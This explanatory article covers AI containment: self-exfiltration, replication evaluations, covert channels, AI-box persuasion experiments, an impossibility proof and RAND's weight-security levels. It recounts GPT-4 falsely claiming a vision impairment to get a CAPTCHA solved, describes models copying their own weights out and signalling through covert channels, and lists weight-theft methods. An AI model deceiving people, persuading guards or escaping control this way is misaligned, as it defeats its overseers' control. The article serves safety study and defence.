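# Containing AI systems that can copy or modify themselves, and whether closed development can keep them in

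## What containment means and the ways a model can get out

AI containment means keeping an artificial intelligence system within limits its operator sets on where its files go, how many copies of it run, and what it does to the outside world. Computer scientists have worked on confining untrusted programs since the early 1970s. The problem has returned with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they can now write and run software. Some researchers expect these models to become able to copy themselves across networks or change themselves without anyone's permission. They disagree about whether the organisation that built such a system could contain it.

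### What there is to contain

A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of a task force on protecting AI data centres, describes them as massive matrices. They are mostly stored in specialised buildings full of high-performance AI chips, and sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference, and needs little else from the developer.

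A model by itself only turns text into more text, so it needs a scaffold to act. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in steps. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four agents this way, and their loop is typical. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the available kinds of action. The model writes out its reasoning and then an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out the action on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), adds the result to the prompt, and prompts the model again. The evaluators used GPT-4 and Claude over the internet, through OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid services. The weights were therefore in one place and the actions happened in another, and an operator who wants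 to contain such a system has to watch both.

A company that offers a model as a web service can switch off the servers, close a customer's account, or retrain the model to refuse more requests, because every request passes through computers that the company controls. None of these measures affects a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine. Whoever holds that copy can easily duplicate it, and the developer cannot count or delete the duplicates. Thiergart adds that the holder can remove the safety training that the developer put in before deployment.

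Closed development means building a model without publishing its weights and allowing access only within the developer or through a controlled service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. "Release" usually refers to a product launch, but for containment it is more useful to define it as any event after which the developer can no longer withdraw the model, whether publication, theft, leak or escape. A theft counts as a release even if nobody has noticed it, but opening a chatbot to the public does not, because the company can still turn it off.

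### Six ways out

1. The developer publishes the weights. GPT-J, a language model that Kinniment and colleagues asked their agents to install on a rented server, is open source, and anyone can do the same.
2. Outsiders steal the weights. A foreign intelligence service might break into a developer's network and copy the files. Security specialists grade defences against such thieves on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (the most capable states).
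3. An insider leaks them. Thiergart told the audience that a Google engineer had walked out of the company the year before with over 500 documents about chip design. Those were documents and not weights, but an employee with the right access could carry out weights too.
4. The model moves its own weights. Exfiltration is the general term for moving weights out of the developer's systems without permission, and self-exfiltration is the term when the model does it. Imagine a model that works as a programmer inside the company, has access to the storage system, and copies its own files to an outside server.
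5. The model acts on outside systems while its weights stay put. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, recounts a test in which GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. (A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out.) The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.
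6. Somebody else builds an equivalent. A rival can train its own model from scratch, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce part of its ability. A stolen idea can help as well: Thiergart warns that the secret behind a training method may be only a couple of lines of code, which makes it harder to guard than the weights are.

A model can act on outside systems, or a rival can build an equivalent, without any weights leaving the developer. This is easy to overlook because much of the discussion of AI security concerns weight theft. Perfectly secured weights would have made no difference to the TaskRabbit worker. Neither case fits the definition of release neatly. A model that misbehaves on other people's computers from inside its developer's data centre has broken containment, but the developer can still shut it down. If a rival publishes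 a model of the same strength, the capability is permanently available outside the first developer's control, even though that developer's containment never failed.

### Confinement in 1973 and a worm in 1988

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gave the problem its classic form in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives private data to a program somebody else wrote. Computer scientists already knew fairly well how to stop such a program from reading files it wasn't allowed to read. Lampson wanted to stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner.

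The note lists ways this could happen, starting with the most obvious. The program might save the data in a file that its owner can open, or send the owner a message. It might hide a few bits of information in the bill for its services. It might also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program could read a signal from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel. As long as the program has any effect on the machine, careful encoding can get information through such a channel, though perhaps very slowly.

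Total isolation, which forbids a program from calling any other program, would prevent leaks, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical" because even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry information. The alternative was a trusted supervisor program whose designers list every possible channel and block each one. Lampson thought this feasible, though he conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Blocking them all could also take a lot of resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage could use fewer by capping how much information the covert channels can carry.

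Both sides of the present argument can find support in Lampson's note. Pessimists can point to the channels that nobody has thought of, and security engineers can point to the cap, which survives today as the egress limit, a ceiling on how much data can leave a facility in a given time. But Lampson worried about a program whose author had planned the leak in advance, whereas the worry about an advanced AI system is that it might look for the channels itself.

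Lampson's program leaked data but stayed where it was. The best-known early program that spread was a self-copying one that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released from a computer at MIT on 2 November 1988. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), whose own machines were hit, describes it as an experiment that multiplied much faster than Morris had intended. Morris and a friend at Harvard anonymously sent out instructions for killing the program, but it had already clogged the network so badly that the instructions arrived too late.

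GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, states that the program reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the just over 60,000 machines on the internet. It apparently did no permanent damage, although GAO thought that with a few changes it could have done a great deal. Teams at Berkeley and MIT took the code apart, identified the flaws it exploited, and sent out fixes by email and telephone. Most sites were clear after two days by GAO's account, but some organisations stayed off the internet for as long as a week.

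Within hours of starting the program, its author could no longer stop it, but other people stopped it within days. They could do so partly because the program relied on a short list of weaknesses, and once administrators had fixed those, it had no other way to spread.

### Worms, copies and changes

*The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), a memo for the network's engineers, defined a worm as a program that runs independently and can spread complete working copies of itself to other machines. A virus inserts itself into another program and needs that program to run. Morris's program was a worm, although newspapers called it a virus.

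Like a worm, a self-replicating AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. A worm is small, and Morris's could run on ordinary machines of two common makes if they used the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. A capable language model has to copy enormous files and find expensive chips to run them on, which should make it slower and easier to detect. But it can try another approach when one fails, whereas an ordinary worm has a fixed set of methods.

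Self-modification is a separate ability, in which a system changes its own scaffold, stored notes, weights or successor. A model that rewrites the notes it will read tomorrow has modified itself without making a copy, while a worm can fill a network with copies that never change. People worry most about systems that can do both. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that if copies can vary, those better at earning money or evading detection will displace the rest, so the population would drift towards traits that help it survive, regardless of what its makers wanted. The argument rests on an analogy with natural selection, and nobody has observed this process in escaped AI systems, but it does explain why the 1988 worm clean-up may be a poor guide to removing them.

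### Autonomous replication and adaptation

In 2023, people who test AI models grouped these abilities under one name. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, to test whether early versions of the model could replicate and gather resources on their own. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. It then examined whether this system, starting on a rented server with a little money and an account for a language-model service, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. OpenAI reported that the model was "ineffective" at this. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems.

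The copies in that test would have been copies of the scaffold, each sending its requests to the same paid service. The company running the service could have stopped them all by closing the account, but that would not stop a system that ran on its own copy of the weights.

ARC Evals, the team within ARC that did this work and later became METR, explained on an early version of its website why autonomous replication deserved its own test. If a model cannot replicate autonomously, that is a simple, checkable reason to think it unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Once a model can, its developer needs some other reason. One possibility the team offered was that the model is restricted to certain actions and strong security prevents its theft, which amounts to relying on containment.

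Kinniment and colleagues, from the same team, supplied the fuller term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, whether by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to a different one.

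Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or theft, when the system or anyone else could use the weights. A model can therefore meet the ARA threshold without being able to escape. Another model might be able to escape but unable to support itself afterwards.

The researchers tested their four agents on twelve tasks, including setting up GPT-J on a server, writing a script to restart the agent whenever its machine rebooted, and retraining a small open model to handle longer texts. They chose tasks easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) itself, so a system capable of ARA should complete most or all of them. When a model refused a task, a human overseer edited out the refusal, because the aim was to measure ability rather than willingness. The agents completed only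 the easiest tasks, and the team called them "far from capable" of ARA. It also warned that better scaffolds or further training might improve the same models' performance, and that the results gave no good assurance about the next generation. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, so the results are out of date, and researchers have since run replication experiments on much stronger models.

### Where the disagreement lies

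There are three main answers to whether a developer can contain an advanced system. The first is that no enclosure will hold a sufficiently capable system. The second is that strong security can hold it. The third is that closing some laboratories does not stop others from releasing the same capability.

One person can hold more than one of these views. Thiergart works on the highest tier of security but said in the talk that "we cannot contain ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability). Thiergart still argues for building strong containment because it gives people time to find something better.

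The answers part on four questions, and there is at least some evidence on each:

- Can AI systems replicate, outside a test that somebody has arranged for them?
- What does self-modification change, if the system that an operator tested is no longer quite the system that is running?
- Have closed developers kept things in so far?
- Could anyone shut down a system that had escaped? Grey and Segerie expect that switching off servers would stop working once replication became reliable, whereas administrators cleared the worm of 1988 from most machines within three days.

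## The argument that no enclosure can hold a sufficiently capable system

This argument is much older than today's language models. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, presented a version of it to a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected machines to exceed human intelligence within thirty years. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could use such machines safely by keeping them under rules or behind physical barriers and examining their results. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

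Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. An hour for the masters is then about 114 years for the prisoner. He had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's time, only minutes outside, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally let the prisoner out.

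This prisoner thinks faster than the masters but is no cleverer. Vinge called that "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone could do everything, because a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. He thought a machine that also reasoned better than people would be profoundly different, though he found it hard to describe. His doubt about speed applies to the prison story too. Extra thinking time doesn't tell a prisoner what is outside the house if the data link doesn't carry that information, and the prisoner's advice frees nobody until a master acts on it. The story works because the masters want the advice. Ignoring all of it would make them much safer but leave them no reason to keep a prisoner.

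Vinge had a separate objection to building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave it clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that human competition would favour the unrestricted ones. This objection depends only on developers competing, not on a guess about how a superhuman mind would behave.

### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, thought that a superhuman AI would persuade its guards to let it out. Many people respond to stories like Vinge's by saying that the guards can always refuse. In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to demonstrate his view by playing the AI himself. In the exercise, one player plays an AI sealed in a computer that can communicate only by text, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can let it out. They talk in private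 for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refuses at the end, the AI player pays a small sum agreed in advance.

Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake. Both gatekeepers let him out. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* counts five games by Yudkowsky in all, including a later round of three in which he lost two.

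Outsiders know little else about what happened. The rules forbid the players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent, and Yudkowsky has not published the transcripts. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he didn't want people to read the transcripts and decide that the arguments wouldn't have worked on them.

After the second game he wrote a fuller protocol. The AI player may not offer real money, make real threats, or win by a trick, such as getting the gatekeeper to type the release words in answer to another question. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character. A single gatekeeper makes the decision and may not consult friends.

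Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and it's hard to rate them higher. A player with $20 at stake can give in more easily than a real guard, and a real operator need not give one person sole power to release the system. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try. On the other hand, a human played the AI, and a more capable system might be more persuasive. Because of the secrecy, no one can work out which of these differences mattered most, or whether the winning arguments would have any force outside a game. A later player claims two more wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and advises gatekeepers to resist all sympathy for the AI and never to play against a friend. If the wins depend largely on emotional pressure, then an enclosure's security depends partly on the guards' temperament and their relationship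 with the system.

### A proof that no test can clear every program

The role-plays concern one weak point, the person who can let the system out. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a more general claim. It supposes that somebody has built a perfect box, and that human experts can test a superintelligence inside it before deciding whether to let it out. It argues that no procedure could correctly judge in every case whether a superintelligence is harmless, and derives this from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

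Turing studied the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program doesn't settle the matter, because a program still going after a million steps might stop at the next one, as David Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Suppose a procedure, Halts, always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program that runs Halts on itself and does the opposite of whatever Halts returns. If Halts returns "stops", the program loops forever, and if Halts returns "runs forever", the program stops. Halts is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

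Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would give us a perfect test for halting:

1. Assume that a procedure called Harm exists. It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if that ever finishes, runs a routine that harms humans.
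3. T harms nobody by itself, because it runs in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine.
4. Give HaltHarm to the procedure Harm. The answer TRUE means that T halts on I, and FALSE means that it does not.
5. Since this works for every T and every I, Harm solves the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

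In symbols, Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T(I) halts. Nobody has to run HaltHarm, because the checker only has to decide whether it would cause harm. The proof doesn't depend on a particular definition of harm. Henry Gordon Rice had shown in 1953 that the same limit applies to any non-trivial property of what programs do (one that some programs have and others lack). Alfonseca and colleagues add that "is superintelligent" is such a property, so there can be no general test for whether a superintelligence has arrived.

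The argument so far concerns the set of all programs, but an operator wants to know about one AI system. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a superintelligence is a program that takes the state of the world as input and can simulate any other program, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. Predicting what this one program will do on every possible input would then be as hard as predicting what every program will do. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

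The same problem had come up in computer security decades earlier. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a program that runs the virus detector on itself before acting. It infects other programs if the detector labels it clean and infects nothing if the detector labels it a virus, so the detector is wrong either way. No detector can therefore classify every program correctly by examining its code. Evans reaches the same conclusion with an argument closer to that of Alfonseca and colleagues, using a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then infects a file.

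Cohen also observed that a defender can build a detector for any particular virus, but that for any detector, an attacker can write a virus that gets past it. These observations are more useful in practice than the theorem. His example was a virus whose first line was always 1234567. A scanner could recognise the virus by that line, but an attacker who knew about the scanner could change the line to 123456.

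### How far the proof reaches

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It objected that operators want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved much more complicated programs correct, including an operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

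The assumption that the system can simulate any program is meant to block this reply, so CSER disputed that too. It argued that developers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that even a very capable system would mostly run routines that help with its current problem. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with pencil, paper and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER pointed out that we hardly call people unpredictable in principle because of this, since they have reasons for choosing what to work out.

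I find this a convincing argument against the theorem as a claim about every possible superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about the systems companies build.

Kinniment and colleagues built their scaffolds to run whatever commands the model writes, and customers pay for that ability. Such an agent executes arbitrary programs, so it comes closer to meeting the assumption than CSER's carefully engineered machine does.

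The operator of such an agent can also isolate the program instead of predicting what it will do. A web browser runs code from strangers' websites without first working out what the code will do. It keeps the code away from the rest of the computer, and this usually works. The impossibility proofs also depend on this kind of isolation. In step 3, T can do no harm because it is cut off from the world. The arbitrary program in Evans's proof might already be a virus, so he redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the files and destroys the copy afterwards, without having to determine whether the program is a virus. The theorem therefore limits the vetting of programs and leaves open how securely a program could be isolated.

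The title of the 2021 paper obscures this because the paper uses an unusual definition of containment. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. No theorem rules out a policy of refusing to run anything without a proof of safety, but that policy meets only the first condition because it also blocks many harmless programs. Cohen considered a less strict standard for viruses, in which a detector raises some false alarms and misses some infections but catches many others.

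Refusing to run any system that hasn't been proven safe could mean giving up very useful ones, though. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification, which means proving programs correct, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They doubt that it could ever cover a machine built to help with epidemics or climate change and equipped with powerful sensors. Better verification techniques could overturn that judgement.

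Another objection is that Turing's result concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Evans explains that halting is decidable in theory for a real machine. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it hasn't stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The objection is correct, but it doesn't help an operator, because even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allow some 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to step through.

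Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with busy beavers, which are very small programs that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. The best one they knew of with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and the best with six runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. They concede that a problem that is undecidable in general can still have an answer for each fixed size of program, but the method of finding the answer must grow more complex without limit as the programs grow.

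The same proof applies to ordinary software. People use their phones even though, as Alfonseca and colleagues admit, nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war. The researchers question whether this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, particularly one that adapts through machine learning. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from a view about what such a system would be like rather than from the theorem.

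The claim narrowed over time. The preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) described containment as impossible in principle. The 2021 version says this only of "total containment", and adds that approximate methods would leave, at best, an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, was less careful, and quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, calling the containment algorithm "unusable". Yuan (2021), reporting on the paper for a technology news site, quotes Manuel Alfonseca's caveat that if nobody ever builds human-level AI, the theorem "will become just a theoretical exercise".

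Even after these objections, the proof rules out a universal safety test. No regulator or laboratory can have a procedure that correctly judges every AI system, so any guarantee has to rest on facts about the particular system and the limits around it, and may lapse when the system changes. Cohen's second observation also still holds. It matters more for AI than it did for the viruses of 1984, because a capable AI system could act as both the virus and the author, who may study the detector.

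Even a tiny error rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful action in a million, and the errors are independent. A system that attempts a million harmful actions has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the checker. A system that has worked out where the checker fails needs far fewer attempts. This doesn't mean escape is inevitable, because the operator can limit the number of attempts, investigate the failed ones, and put another barrier behind the checker.

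### What isolation costs

A simpler argument against boxes requires no computability theory. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy (2011) took up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of whether anyone could run a superintelligence in a setting from which nothing leaks. People have to observe a system to learn anything from it, and once they do, information has left the enclosure and may affect what they do next. A system that could predict its observers well enough might choose its behaviour to influence them.

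Information that goes into the box matters too, because it helps the system predict the people outside. A designer who took this seriously would tell the system as little as possible about human beings. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so their developers have given up this precaution before testing begins.

Some of the leaks would be physical. Yampolskiy's essay *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in a 1973 note, and engineers can remove it by taking away the AI's control of the fan. They cannot remove the system's answers in the same way, because the operator wants them.

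An operator can still choose how much information to let out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2012 about an "oracle AI", which takes no action except to answer questions. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that people would remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or might come to depend on the oracle. It still rates oracles as strictly safer than AI systems with general freedom to act, and recommends further precautions. Yampolskiy went further and suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers. That leaves very little room for persuasion, but it also prevents the system from providing an explanation, a design or a piece of software.

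Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, grouped the ways of limiting what a superintelligence can do under four headings, which Alfonseca and colleagues summarise:

- boxing, which restricts the system's physical and informational contact with the world;
- incentives, which make it depend on rewards that humans control;
- stunting, which runs it on inferior hardware or gives it inferior data;
- tripwires, which shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

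Boxing and stunting have the most obvious drawbacks, since a thoroughly boxed system can't do much for its owner and a stunted one does its work worse. A tripwire interferes little until it goes off, but then it stops useful work along with the danger, and an operator who tires of false alarms may be tempted to make it less sensitive. Vinge's remark about competition applies to the design of a box because a developer who accepts these drawbacks may lose customers to one who doesn't.

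How much usefulness an operator must give up for safety depends heavily on the task. If an operator wants a proof of a mathematical theorem and has a small, trusted program to check it, nobody has to read the system's reasoning or believe its claims, although the choice among several valid proofs could in principle carry a hidden message. An operator who wants a business plan has to read it and be persuaded by it. If an agent writes software, the operator may run it on important machines, and an agent with access to email and the web is acting outside the box by design. The argument from usefulness is therefore weak when applied to checkable proofs and very strong when applied to agents with email and web access.

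Testing raises the same difficulty before a system has any customers. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, expect prudent teams to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks) extensively before using it. They worry that testing a system at or above human level may itself be unsafe. A test shows little about how a system behaves with real tools and people unless it includes something like them, and each addition gives the system more that it could use to escape.

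Several writers who think boxes will eventually fail still want people to build them. Yampolskiy thinks long-term confinement is unlikely to succeed, but he proposed a protocol for it in the hope of giving researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Alfonseca and colleagues quote him as holding that nobody should let an AI out of its box under any circumstances. Turchin (2021) considers confinement a poor solution by itself but a useful extra measure, and models it on nuclear power stations, which have several levels of defence, one behind another.

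The argument that containment will eventually fail is strongest where people read a system's output and act on it. It is weaker as a prediction that the model's own files will get out. A limit on outgoing data might keep the weights in but still let through a few persuasive sentences, which are far smaller. Those sentences could persuade a reader to open a wider channel, so the operator has to make sure that no single person can open one.

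## The argument that strong security can keep model weights in

People who think security can work start from the fact that nobody can run a model somewhere else without copying its weights, whereas a prisoner can persuade a guard in a few sentences. Defenders have to guard a particular set of files, and banks, armies and software companies already guard valuable files. They don't have to predict what a superintelligence would do or vet every program it might write, so the impossibility proofs don't rule out this approach.

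*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), based largely on interviews with 32 specialists in security and AI, makes this argument in detail. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) fill terabytes of storage. The model's architecture, its structure before training, is so much smaller that an engineer could memorize it and leave with it. Many employees need to know the architecture, but very few need to read the weights. Most researchers only need to run the model or train it further, and customers only need its answers. A developer can therefore keep the weights in a few places and let people use the model without letting them copy the weights.

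Most of the value also lies in the weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival trying to reproduce such a model would also need the data and the expertise. A thief with the weights could skip all of that, but would still need the architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal, and chips to run the model. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

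Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already protect secrets that many people rely on but nobody reads. They keep their most important keys in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, which sign documents with the keys but never reveal them. RAND advocates something similar for model weights.

The comparison with signing keys is imperfect. A key is tiny and signing is a simple operation, whereas a popular model runs on many chips at once and has to answer requests from the internet all day, so its developer can't simply isolate it.

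### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers began by collecting ways in which somebody might steal weights. They kept a method if they found evidence that it had worked in a real attack, or if several experts testified that states used it in secret. They also kept some newer methods, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work. That left 38 methods in nine categories:

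- running unauthorised code, for instance through software that nobody has updated;
- stealing or guessing employees' credentials;
- breaking the access control system itself;
- going round that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights;
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation;
- eavesdropping, or crossing into networks that have no outside connection;
- physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover;
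- tampering with suppliers' products or services;
- working on people through bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

Excellent defences in one category do nothing for the others. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed administrator.

The researchers then defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and asked the experts how likely each class would be to succeed with each method in a single operation. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent. Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for the third, which includes crime syndicates, and 5 for the top one. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for the fourth and 5 for the top. Eight of the 38 methods are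 like this, with only the two strongest classes having much chance of success. RAND suspects that many companies haven't thought about these eight.

The scores are rough averages of opinion, and even a score of 1 can leave a substantial risk over repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 89 per cent. RAND generally introduces a defence against a method at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. A company could therefore meet a level in full and still lack a defence against a method that its expected attackers would occasionally use successfully.

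### The five security levels

Each level describes the security needed to stop the matching class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Log all access to the weights; require a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; hire outsiders to test the defences |
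| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Keep weights in a few central stores; let people use them only through interfaces that hinder copying; run an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Put the weights on physically separate machines; keep them encrypted during use; ban phones nearby |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely; post armed guards; let nobody work on the system alone |

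SL2 is mostly ordinary good security practice, applied thoroughly. It isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly and must work through an interface. Even a function that returned only one weight at a time would let a user extract the whole model by calling it repeatedly. RAND suggests three safer arrangements. Staff can use a few functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns text. They can run any code they like on a machine with a tight limit on outgoing data. Or they can work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connection and which no storage device may enter or leave.

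Under the benchmark, at most 100 people may also run their own code behind the data limit, 50 may use the isolated room, and 20 may copy the weights. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Staff with access go through extensive screening every six months, and the company trains everyone to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

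These rules hinder useful work, including work on safety. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) gives users full access to the weights and so fails SL3. A developer that wants to meet SL3 and still do interpretability research has to rebuild those tools or move the researchers into the isolated room.

SL4 costs even more. At critical points, RAND wants simple, specialised devices that cannot run arbitrary code, because it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware there. The benchmark calls for a security team of about a hundred people with power to veto product decisions. Popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass its review, because they depend on too much outside code.

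RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 100 with two layers, 1 in 10,000 with four and 1 in 100 million with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If all eight rely on the same administrator, an attacker who can bribe that administrator can get through all of them at once.

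The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

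### Keeping weights encrypted while a chip uses them

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit. To calculate with them, though, a chip has to decrypt them, and at that moment anyone who controls the machine may be able to copy them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It relies on a trusted execution environment, which is a walled-off part of the hardware that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, cannot read. RAND describes how it should work for model weights:

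1. The environment generates an encryption key and never lets it out.
2. The weights stay encrypted under that key everywhere else.
3. The environment runs only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed cryptographically.
4. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the model's response and nothing more.

With confidential computing, someone who took over the surrounding machine would find only encrypted weights, and couldn't load a program to output the decrypted ones because it would lack the right signature. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next strategic step, but they also thought the technology was immature. The versions available for AI chips in mid-2024 had no protection against physical attack, so a thief with access to the hardware might still steal the weights.

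For SL5, RAND proposes a hardware security module built for AI. The weights would exist only inside sealed devices that could run and fine-tune the model but had no way of outputting the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals but knew of no working example. A large model needs many such devices exchanging data at high speed, and someone would have to work out how to do that securely. Sealed devices also would not prevent distillation.

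### What SL5 would take to build

Engineers have since begun to turn SL5 into instructions that a builder could follow. A first version of a standard, from 2026, adds 43 controls to a catalogue of security controls that the US government already uses. The new controls are grouped into ten families and cover matters such as access, staff, suppliers and communications. This version deliberately covers only measures that take years to arrange, so that developers who start now could still have SL5 in 2028 or 2029.

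The weights are kept in enclaves, which are networks isolated except for a few controlled interfaces. An enclave occupies a single site and contains every system that needs to read the weights directly. Only tested and signed code may run there, so researchers cannot experiment interactively. They run faster experiments on a wider secure network around the enclaves, which also has no outside connections.

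Enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other over a network. If a developer needs to move more data out of an enclave than its limit allows, somebody has to carry it on encrypted physical media. This is awkward for a company that wants to train one model across several sites, and the engineers list it as an open problem.

Ordinary traffic between buildings on the wider network passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one device has a flaw or a back door, an eavesdropper still has to get past the other. The precaution costs little and gives buyers a specific way to require independent layers of security.

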